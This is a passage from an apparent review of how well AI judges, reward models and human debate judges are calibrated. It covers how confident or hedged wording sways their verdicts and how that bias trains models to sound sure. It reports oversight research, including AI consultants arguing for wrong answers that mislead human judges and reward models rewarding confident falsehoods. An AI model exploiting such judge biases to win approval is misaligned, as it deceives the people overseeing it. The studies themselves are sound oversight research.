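All six judges were overconfident on average. For Jev, Decider, Clef and d1, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was between .083 and .136. The two GPT-6 models had higher ECEs, .157 for gpt-6-sol and .187 for gpt-6-luna. Changing the number of bins or using bins of equal size did not change the ranking by ECE.

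Liu and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict the log-odds that an error was present from the log-odds of the judge's probability. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the probabilities are too extreme. The median slope was .96 for Clef and .36 for gpt-6-sol. With a slope of .36 and no other bias, a reported 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 69%.

The judges tended to be more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones. For every judge and error type, the 95% interval for AUROC was above .5. The average AUROCs were modest, from .67 for gpt-6-luna to .73 for Decider and Clef.

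The most extreme case at high confidence was gpt-6-sol, which reported at least .9 on 88% of its decisions, including 69% of its errors. Its accuracy still rose with confidence. The other 12% of decisions contained 31% of the errors, so a verdict below .9 was roughly three times as likely to be wrong as one at or above it. Someone who accepted every verdict at .9 or above would recheck only 12% of the decisions but miss more than two thirds of the errors.

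Clef reported high confidence far less often, giving .9 or more on 25% of its decisions, which contained 10% of its errors. The comparison isn't entirely fair to gpt-6-sol, because it stated its probabilities while the decision models returned theirs directly. Liu and colleagues also used only one prompt for each task.

Calibration varied more between datasets than between judges. Among the decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the model for 15%. The next table shows averages over the five decision models:

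| Error type | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | .07 | .093 | .74 |
| Factual contradiction | .07 | .103 | .70 |
| Factual fabrication | .08 | .134 | .75 |
| Logical inconsistency | .13 | .136 | .70 |
| Instruction inconsistency | .14 | .145 | .64 |

For every decision model, the relation between confidence and accuracy differed significantly between error types. When the same judge reports 90% confidence, its accuracy can therefore depend on which type of error it is checking for. The type of error may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in other ways, such as subject and length.

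The curve for gpt-6-luna on context inconsistency is the clearest failure in the study, with accuracy below one half at every confidence level from .55 to .95. The judge flagged 70% of the faithful responses and was right on only about 54% of all items, whereas answering "no error" every time would have been right on 65%. Since overall accuracy was still above one half, the verdicts outside that range, presumably those above .95, must have been right more often. A user could not have trusted a verdict at .9 noticeably more than one at .6, but might have found the very highest confidence levels somewhat useful.

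### What the confidence cascade gained

If a judge's low-confidence verdicts are more likely to be wrong, consulting another judge on just those verdicts should raise accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this with a cascade of three decision models for each error type. The most accurate model judges every item and passes the ones it is least confident about to the second model, which does the same. The third model decides the rest. They varied the share passed on at each of the two handovers from 0% to 50% in 10-point steps, which gives 36 combinations.

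Picking the best of 36 combinations on the same items used to test them makes the result look too good. As a check, the researchers also used cross-fitting, choosing the shares on four fifths of the items and testing them on the remaining fifth. The table gives balanced accuracy, and its last column gives the lead over gpt-6-sol with its 95% interval.

| Error type | Best decision model | Cascade, best of 36 | Cascade, cross-fitted | Cross-fitted lead over gpt-6-sol |
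|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 0.1 (−2.3 to 2.5) |
| Factual fabrication | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 2.3 (−0.2 to 4.8) |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 1.6 (−0.1 to 3.2) |
| Logical inconsistency | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | −3.9 (−5.8 to −1.8) |
| Instruction inconsistency | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | −7.4 (−9.7 to −5.0) |

On the first three types, the cascades made statistically significant gains of 1.6 to 2.8 points over their best members after cross-fitting. Their leads over gpt-6-sol are not statistically significant, because the intervals include zero. The cascades therefore matched gpt-6-sol on these types at 1% to 3% of its cost, but there isn't enough evidence that they beat it. The cross-fitted figures are still slightly too high, because the researchers used all the items to choose and order the three models.

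The gains were largest when the first model passed 20% to 30% of the items to a second judge, and shrank when it passed more. This fits a pattern in which the first model is right more often when it is more confident, since a second judge improved its least confident verdicts but the more confident ones were better without one. On logical inconsistency, passing any share of the items made the result worse.

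### Curves close to the diagonal

Jev's confidence has roughly matched its accuracy in some tests. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared it with 16 other judges on pairwise choices and on checking answers against evidence. When Jev's confidence was at least .9, it was right on 94.7% of 3,744 items, about what a calibrated judge should achieve in that range. GPT-6 Astra, a larger and far more expensive OpenAI model, was right on 94.4% of the same items.

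Jev's confidence also fell on harder material. Li and colleagues fixed a confidence threshold in advance and had GPT-6 judge any pair on which Jev's confidence fell below it. GPT-6 received 25% of the pairs from RewardBench and 65% of those from the harder JudgeBench, where Jev alone was 12 points less accurate than GPT-6. Jev had a confidence of .9 or more in only 12% to 21% of its errors on pairs, compared with 25% to 41% for GPT-6. Jev reversed 95 verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and three of those had confidence that high.

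In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found similar results when Jev answered yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers and health advice. A typical question was whether an answer mentioned a required point. Labels from teaching assistants or physicians served as the standard. Jev's ECE was between .056 and .096. Decider's was .084 on the chemistry answers but .148 on the health advice, where its probabilities were too extreme at both ends.

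The wording of the question may matter too. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev statements whose exact probability could be calculated from the supplied data. Jev's probabilities were off by .08 on average when it answered yes or no, and by .24 when it chose between the labels "True" and "False".

### Flat curves

The same judge can have a flat curve on other tasks. In most of their tests, Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev choose a level on a rating scale, and counted a verdict as right if it matched the rounded average of the human ratings. They used a rescaled confidence that is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With three options, a value of .75 means that the chosen one has a probability of about .83. The table shows how often Jev was wrong:

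| Material judged | Confidence .25 to .5 | .5 to .75 | .75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to everyday questions | 43.8% | 49.6% | 13.5% |
| Chatbot replies, all criteria except "engaging" | 33.3% | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| The same replies, "engaging" only | 81.8% | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| Essays by English learners | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.2% |

On the chatbot replies, confidence was a very good guide for most criteria but useless for whether a reply was engaging, though that last result is based on only 59 verdicts. On the essays, the AUROC was .49, almost exactly chance.

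The essay results suggest that confidence can fail when a judge applies a stricter standard than the raters. The raters gave 36% of the essay scores at levels 4 and 5, while Jev and the LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested gave almost none. Such a judge can be sure of its reading of the scale and still miss the raters' label nearly every time. Confidence also failed on several other criteria where Jev erred mostly in one direction, although essay vocabulary was an exception, with an AUROC of .62.

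Jev's confidence had an AUROC of .70 for the long answers as a whole but only .41 for their factuality, the result that bears most directly on truth. Jev disagreed with the human label on 59% of the 118 answers. With so few answers, the margin of error on the AUROC is roughly .10, so confidence may have been uninformative (an AUROC of .50) rather than misleading. The raters also disagreed with each other about most of these answers, so their averaged label is an uncertain measure of truth.

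Confidence did much better on a criterion called "correctness" in another set, with an AUROC of .76. Those labels are an even weaker measure of truth, because they almost duplicate the same raters' overall helpfulness scores (correlation .94). Jev may have been good at predicting when people would find an answer helpful.

Flat curves also appear outside rating scales and decision models. Li and colleagues had judges assess long passages of ordinary prose without a reference text. Every LLM judge they tested was close to chance and still reported high confidence, which leaves little room for accuracy to rise with confidence. They also found that Jev's confidence was less informative when the wrong answer in a pair was written more elaborately (AUROC .76) than when the two answers were matched in style (.84).

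### Confident errors that judges share

Judges often make the same confident mistakes, so a second judge's agreement is not a good test of a confident verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all, and looked up three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%.

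Some agreement is expected because judges may share a general tendency, such as strict marking. To account for this, the researchers counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. These rates predicted 50% agreement. For Decider's most confident errors, the LLM judges agreed in 87% of verdicts, compared with a predicted 48%.

The human labels may explain some of these errors. Raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings. The judges may all have read the criterion in the same reasonable way, and the averaged label may reflect a different reading. That can't explain the other ten errors, on which the raters were unanimous. It also can't explain a similar result on the health advice, where the physicians were unanimous on 11 of 12 errors and the LLM judges still repeated 32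 of 36 verdicts.

Passing a verdict to another judge helps only if that judge is right where the first was wrong, so shared errors limit what a cascade can gain. In the hallucination study, Decider and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on 13% of the context-inconsistency items that at least one of them got wrong, compared with 50% for logical inconsistency. Cascades of decision models helped on context inconsistency but not on logical inconsistency, where those models' errors also overlapped most.

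Combining judges helped on JudgeBench. Tian and colleagues had one model, the fuser, make a final choice after seeing the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several others. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and the ECE fell from 12 points to 6. A simple majority vote was right on 80% of the pairs. The fuser overruled the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them, so it must have used information in the explanations that was missing from the votes. But the results depended heavily on the choice of fuser. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than on its own, with accuracy falling from 77% to 69% and ECE rising from 12 points to 21.

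## Calibration of human judges

The best binned data on human calibration come from experiments in which people judge questions they can't check themselves, with help from better-informed advisers. Researchers run these experiments to learn how people could supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers to a question and the judge decides which is correct. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The experimenters randomly assign the adviser either the correct or the incorrect answer, so the adviser argues for the wrong one about half the time.

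*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. Nineteen people served as advisers and judges, 12 of them from a university debating team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

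log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Reporting 50% earns −1 before the penalty, while putting 99% on the wrong answer earns −6.6. Apart from the small charge for continuing, this is a proper score, like log loss. The screen showed judges what they would score if either answer proved correct, and they learned the correct answer after each session. Few people who rate AI answers get this much help with calibration.

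### The 2023 curves

The ECE in the table is for final verdicts, in bins 10 percentage points wide.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human advisers | 154 | 84% | .11 |
| Consultancy, human adviser | 96 | 74% | .17 |
| Debate, GPT-4 advisers | 87 | 78% | .16 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | .17 |

Judges were best calibrated in human debate, but the samples are small. If the verdicts were spread evenly over five bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about .06 on 154 verdicts and .07 on 96, so chance accounts for part of every figure in the table. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the consultancy sessions started months after the debates and the mix of participants changed.

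To get more data in each bin, Michael and colleagues drew their calibration curves from the probabilities at every turn, not just the last. In all four conditions, judges were overconfident in the 90–100% range. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy.

When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident in their final verdict, they were right 88% of the time. Flawed questions may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy, since the advisers' own ratings of the answer key suggest that even a perfect judge would match it only about 92.5% of the time. But Michael and colleagues traced only 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates to bad questions. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either adviser could rebut the other.

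Confident errors lowered judges' scores substantially. In human consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for continuing accounts for at most about .20 of the −1.24, so without it they would have averaged −1.04 at best. If they had put 74% on their chosen answer every time, they would have averaged −.83 before the penalty. In human debate, always putting 84% on the chosen answer would have averaged −.63 before the penalty, compared with roughly −.75 at best for the actual judges. Judges couldn't have known their accuracy in advance, but varying their probabilities lowered their scores more than it raised them.

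The curves also pool judges of very different skill. The two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right on all of them, so their high confidence was justified. The overconfidence at the top of the confidence range must come from other judges, and a single curve can't show how many of them were overconfident.

### Underconfident judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection but had language models as advisers. They recruited 30 people and kept 21 after training, selecting them for agreement with each other and for the quality of their explanations, not for correct answers. The judges gave 953 verdicts in the test phase, with confidence between 5% and 95%.

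Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people without advisers. Their Brier scores were lower (better) with debate. They were underconfident with debate, whether they questioned the advisers or only read a finished transcript.

For finished transcripts, discarding verdicts with confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. If accuracy on all the transcripts was 88%, about 77% of the discarded verdicts were right, even though the judges had given each of them less than 75%. The judges can't have been much overconfident in the remaining verdicts, because they could report at most 95%.

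That limit may partly explain why the overconfidence at the top of the 2023 curves didn't reappear. A judge who would have said 99% had to say 95%, which reduces overconfidence and can turn it into underconfidence. Khan and colleagues also used only questions that earlier readers had all answered correctly and rated unambiguous, and they trained and selected their judges. The two studies therefore don't show whether switching from human to AI advisers affected calibration.

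### Claims on which people already have views

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story, already had opinions on the subject. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease as true or false. In each session, the judge gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

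| Advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | .272 | .231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | .266 | .335 |

Consultancy made the Brier score much worse but barely changed accuracy, so most of the harm came from the confidence judges reported. A judge who gave the same verdicts but reported 60% every time would have scored .240 after consultancy. Debate improved the score, but a judge who always reported 70% would still have done better, at .210. The final calibration curves for both consultancy and debate run below the diagonal, which means judges were overconfident, most of all when they reported confidence above 80%.

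Consultants often talked judges out of correct answers. When a judge began with the right verdict and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge was still right at the end in only 49% of sessions. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points with consultancy and 10 with debate. In a debate, the opponent gives the judge a reason to doubt a persuasive argument.

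Some people gave their chosen answer a confidence below 40, even though there were only two options. They probably meant that they were unsure, but the Brier score treats a confidence of 30 as a 30% chance of being right. This affects the Brier scores both before and after the advice, so the changes in score are more informative than the absolute values.

### Confidence that rises without accuracy

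A larger experiment from October 2026 points the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technical developments such as 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Each person judged one case and rated their confidence before and after the arguments, from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). One debate group chose again between the same statements (in-subtopic debate), while another chose between two related statements that the debate had not covered.

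| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |
| In-subtopic debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, related statements | 89 | 51% | 58% | 53 | 57 |

After consultancy, accuracy fell by two people out of 80, which is not statistically significant, while confidence rose by a statistically significant amount. Consultancy therefore made people more confident without making them more accurate, though the study doesn't establish that it made them less accurate. In-subtopic debate produced statistically significant rises in both accuracy and confidence. However, the debate group started with lower accuracy, which left more room for improvement, and its final accuracy was within the margin of error of the consultancy group's.

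After a debate, more confident verdicts were still more likely to be correct. Carro and colleagues combined the in-subtopic group with people who saw a debate before discussing it with others. Accuracy was 61% for all of these judges' verdicts after the debate, 74% for those with confidence of at least 75, and 75% for those with confidence of at least 85. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the verdicts.

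The researchers also formed groups of three from people who had seen the same debate and took a vote in each group. Weighting each vote by confidence raised the groups' accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%, or two more correct groups out of 72. This difference is too small to show that weighting helped.

### Rating scales and probabilities

Testing calibration requires probabilities, but many studies of people collect only ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 5 doesn't imply any particular accuracy. Dividing by 7 converts it to 71%, but mapping the scale linearly from 50% at 1 to 100% at 7 converts it to 83%. If people who chose 5 were right 77% of the time, they would look underconfident under the first conversion and overconfident under the second. A plot of accuracy against ratings therefore has no diagonal to mark perfect calibration, and an ECE computed from the ratings would depend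 on the conversion.

Researchers can still test the slope, because doing so requires only the order of the ratings. They can check whether people who chose 6 were right more often than people who chose 3, or compute the AUROC. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) collected such ratings from 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. These judges were right only about half the time.

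Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 aren't probabilities if the ends are labelled "not at all confident" and "extremely confident". In Carro and colleagues' consultancy group, the mean rating was 73 and accuracy was 49%, but these are in different units, so the 24-point difference isn't a calibration error. The rise in the mean rating from 57 to 73 is easier to interpret, provided people used the scale in the same way both times. Michael and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking judges for the probability of each answer and scoring those probabilities.

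### Annotators without advisers

Ordinary annotators usually grade or compare answers without advisers, and often without stating how confident they are. None of these five studies provides a calibration curve for annotators working this way, but some of their results are relevant.

Grading a single persuasive answer is more like consultancy than debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. An annotator who can't check an answer is in much the same position as a judge facing one consultant. However, the consultant deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a chatbot may be right far more often and may not be trying to mislead, so annotators may not be overconfident to the same degree as judges in consultancy. Comparing two answers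 is more like debate, but the answers don't rebut each other and may both be wrong, so annotators may not be as well calibrated as judges in debate.

The verdicts that people gave before receiving any advice are more direct evidence. Rahman and colleagues report final accuracy at three levels of initial confidence, along with how often people at each level switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. From these rates one can work out how often they were right at the start:

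| Initial confidence | Right before debate | Right before consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 57% | 49% |
| 40 to 70 | 56% | 55% |
| 70 to 100 | 70% | 68% |

Without assistance, people in the most confident group were right more often than the rest, while the two lower groups differed little in accuracy. But everyone in the top group reported confidence of about 70 or more, so their average confidence was probably well above their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues had chosen difficult claims and people with definite views, so annotators may be better calibrated on easier material.

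People with a misconception can also be about as confident as people without one. Before giving any advice, Carro and colleagues asked people about a general belief on the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Across the three conditions in the table above, the 136 people whose general belief was true chose the correct specific statement 65% of the time, with a mean confidence of 57. The 125 whose belief was false chose correctly 29% of the time, with a mean confidence of 55. Discarding the less confident verdicts would have done little to remove misinformed people.

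By contrast, people seem to recognise when they have no basis for choosing an answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55%, which is appropriate for a question about a story they had never read. Annotators may be most likely to be overconfident on subjects they know a little about, where they have a view but can't check it.

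## How confident wording in an answer affects the verdict

A judge that can't check an answer may rely on how confident its wording sounds. Researchers can test this by varying the wording while keeping the facts the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### The four-cell design

The standard experiment crosses truth with wording, which gives four kinds of answer:

| | Assertive | Hedged |
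|---|---|---|
| Correct | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | I'm not sure, but I think it is Canberra. |
| Incorrect | The capital of Australia is Sydney. | I'm not sure, but I think it is Sydney. |

The key test for a pairwise judge is a choice between a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one, because a judge that favors confident wording will choose the wrong answer.

When both answers are correct, a judge's preference for the more confident one is a weaker finding, since neither choice is false. The judge may use wording only to break ties, and if its task is to rate overall quality, preferring the direct answer may even be reasonable. Such a preference can still teach a model to sound confident, but it doesn't show that the judge would choose a confident false answer over a hedged true one.

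Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose in *One Bias After Another* that a judge able to do the task should rank the assertive correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, then the hedged wrong one, and the assertive wrong one last.

### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges with a new benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took the 20 phrases of certainty and the 20 phrases of doubt that language models use most often, had GPT-4o work them into existing answers, and had people check the results.

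In the pairwise task, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. "Emphatic" means the response contains a phrase such as "very confidently".

| Judge | Both plain | Correct hedged, wrong plain | Correct hedged, wrong emphatic | Correct plain, wrong hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
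| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 96.2 |

Every judge lost accuracy on the decisive comparison. When the wrong answer was plain, the loss ranged from 5 points for GPT-4o to 30 for Llama-3-8B. When the wrong answer was emphatic, the losses were slightly smaller. The judges seem to have penalized any remark about certainty, especially expressions of doubt.

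In the pointwise task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one of 2,000 answers, and decided whether the answer was correct. Hedging lowered the share of GPT-4's correct answers that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while with GPT-4-turbo it rose by two percentage points. GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged.

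Nine people did the same task on 100 of the questions, with three people for each style of wording. They were right 87.3% of the time on both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of 300 per style. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 80% over all 2,000 answers. The human sample is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but a ten-point drop would probably have shown. These people could also see the reference answer, so they had little reason to rely on the wording.

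A penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to only GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8%.

### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find the same penalty for hedging in other languages. They ran a pilot with 80 short answers to five questions, and their judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. When they reviewed the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous.

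They rewrote the sentence templates and built a larger benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain. It has 320 questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with all four kinds of answer to each version, or 5,120 answers. The judge again had a reference answer, and its pointwise accuracy was now 99.8%. It accepted 99.8% of the correct assertive answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors came from an answer key that counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

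The pilot had only 20 correct answers in each style, so its gap was just seven answers. The number of questions also grew when the templates changed, so the rewriting may not explain the whole difference. Still, a few badly written sentences can make a judge look biased against hedging.

The pairwise results were very different. The judge had to pick the more correct answer or declare a tie:

| Pair | Chose assertive | Chose hedged | Tie |
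|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge should have called a tie but almost never did. Wording acted as a tie-breaker in these cases, but it hardly ever overrode the facts, since the judge chose the assertive wrong answer in only two of 1,280 decisive comparisons. The contrast between the pointwise and pairwise results fits what Tripathi and colleagues found for stylistic features in general.

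### Why the two benchmarks disagree

EMBER shows that hedging can turn a judge's verdict against a correct answer, and that it often did so with some judges from 2024. PolyJudge-Uncertain shows that this doesn't always happen, but it can't show that EMBER's penalties were also artefacts, because the two benchmarks differ in several ways.

One difference is the strength of the hedges. PolyJudge-Uncertain uses phrases like "I think" and "probably", while one of EMBER's answers begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might fairly take as declining to answer. PolyJudge-Uncertain's answers are also single sentences built around the reference answer, so the judge can match them to it, whereas EMBER's pairwise judges had no reference. The reference can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o had one in EMBER's pointwise task and still penalised hedging heavily. The judges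 also differed, and Datta and Baitalik used only one.

Neither study recorded how confident the judges were in their verdicts, so the studies show how wording affects accuracy, but not whether a judge's confidence falls when wording has misled it.

### The decisive comparison on newer models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models (preference models used in training), four of them close to the best available. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer and checked whether it still scored higher than a wrong answer with no such hedge. The table averages their results over four sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. I calculated the first column by adding the reported penalty to the second column.

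| Reward model | Correct answer wins, both plain | Correct answer wins when hedged | Same, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 50% | 40% | 49% |

A single mild phrase lowered the three strongest models' accuracy to about chance. On grade-school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the plainly worded wrong answer 73% of the time.

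The correction in the last column doesn't retrain the model. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every new hidden state h before the model computed its score:

h_new = h − (p · h)p.

This restored nearly all the lost accuracy, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The bias therefore seems to be a fairly simple feature of these models, at least for the one phrase the researchers used to find the direction.

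Tests of the newest LLM judges have looked at related cues, such as emotional tone, rather than confident wording itself. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models and seven LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased overall than the decision models. Both answers in each pair were factually correct and one was just less clear, so this is closer to a comparison between equally good answers, which is a weaker test. Good calibration did not protect a decision model from bias.

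Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that confident phrasing could shift LLM judges' choices between summaries with the same content. They propose having the judge write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, before it scores and ranks the summaries. The judge can't change the notes once they are written. None of these three studies ran the decisive comparison on a leading LLM judge of 2026, so the size of the penalty for such judges is unknown.

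### How the bias enters training

A reward model that favours firm wording will teach a language model to sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour stated confidence, using numbers instead of phrases. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, and for a second reward model before and after the researchers retrained it.

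| Test | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8B reward model | Same, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence stated: prefers the better answer | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer "low", worse answer "high": prefers the better | 41% | 48% | 69% |
| Better answer against itself: prefers "high" | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| Worse answer against itself: prefers "high" | 87% | 94% | 38% |

The second row shows the decisive comparison, although "better" in these pairs doesn't always mean true. Adding a random number to the end of the answer lowered ArmoRM from 92% to below half.

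The retraining is the first of two remedies, called PPO-M after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Let R be the reward model's score and σ the function that converts a score difference into a probability. For each pair, the reward model learns to minimise

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)).

The first term rewards it for scoring the better answer higher when that answer states high confidence, and the second rewards it for scoring the worse answer higher when that answer states low confidence.

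The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the answer, obtains a score r for what remains, and compares this with a running average m of recent scores. The reward is then

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

An answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if its stated confidence is 10%. For an answer that scores 1 below average, the signs are reversed.

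Results for a Llama-3 model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, show the effect of each kind of training:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41% | .46 |
| Ordinary | 47% | .43 |
| Ordinary, with prompts that ask for confidence | 44% | .55 |
| PPO-M | 47% | .40 |
| PPO-C | 45% | .35 |

The clearest harm came when the model had to state its confidence during training and the biased reward model scored the result. The effect of ordinary training was less clear. In Leng and colleagues' results, the ECE fell in 13 of 24 comparisons, partly because accuracy rose, although they write that ordinary training worsened calibration. The remedies improved the level of confidence more than they improved discrimination. With PPO-C, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was .49, so the model's confidence did not separate its right answers from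 its wrong ones. Neither remedy uses truth labels, so a model trained this way learns to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, did use labels for truth. They had a language model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model played a listener, and accepted or rejected each answer by how confident it sounded. The researchers blanked out the answer itself so that the listener could not rely on its own knowledge. They then trained the first model to prefer some outcomes to others:

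- A correct answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects are equally good.
- A correct answer that the listener rejects is worse than either.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepts is the worst.

Another test used people as judges and counted only questions whose answers they didn't know. They accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers and 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted almost the same number of correct answers from each, 31 and 30. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55% after training. Part of the gain comes from answering less often, since the trained model gave no answer to 25% of the trivia questions in the automatic test, compared with 1% before training.

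This result for human judges qualifies EMBER's finding. People who had a reference answer ignored the wording, but people without one accepted three quarters of the wrong answers from a model that usually sounded sure.

### How wording bends the calibration curve

A hypothetical example shows how a preference for firm wording affects a judge's calibration. In every pair of answers, the content favours one answer by odds of 4 to 1, and that answer is the truthful one in 80% of pairs. The judge then doubles the odds of whichever answer sounds firmer. Its confidence in the answer favoured by the content rises to 89% (odds of 8 to 1) if that answer sounds firmer and falls to 67% (2 to 1) if the other one does.

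The wording never changes this judge's choice, so it is always right on 80% of pairs. Its calibration curve depends on which answers sound firmer:

| Truthful answer is the firmer one in | Right at 67% confidence | Right at 89% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| two thirds of pairs | 67% | 89% |
| half of pairs | 80% | 80% |
| one third of pairs | 89% | 67% |

In the first row, firm wording is evidence of truth and the judge gives it the right weight, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In the second row, firm wording is unrelated to truth, and the calibration curve is flat. In the third row, false answers are usually worded more firmly than true ones, and the curve slopes downward.

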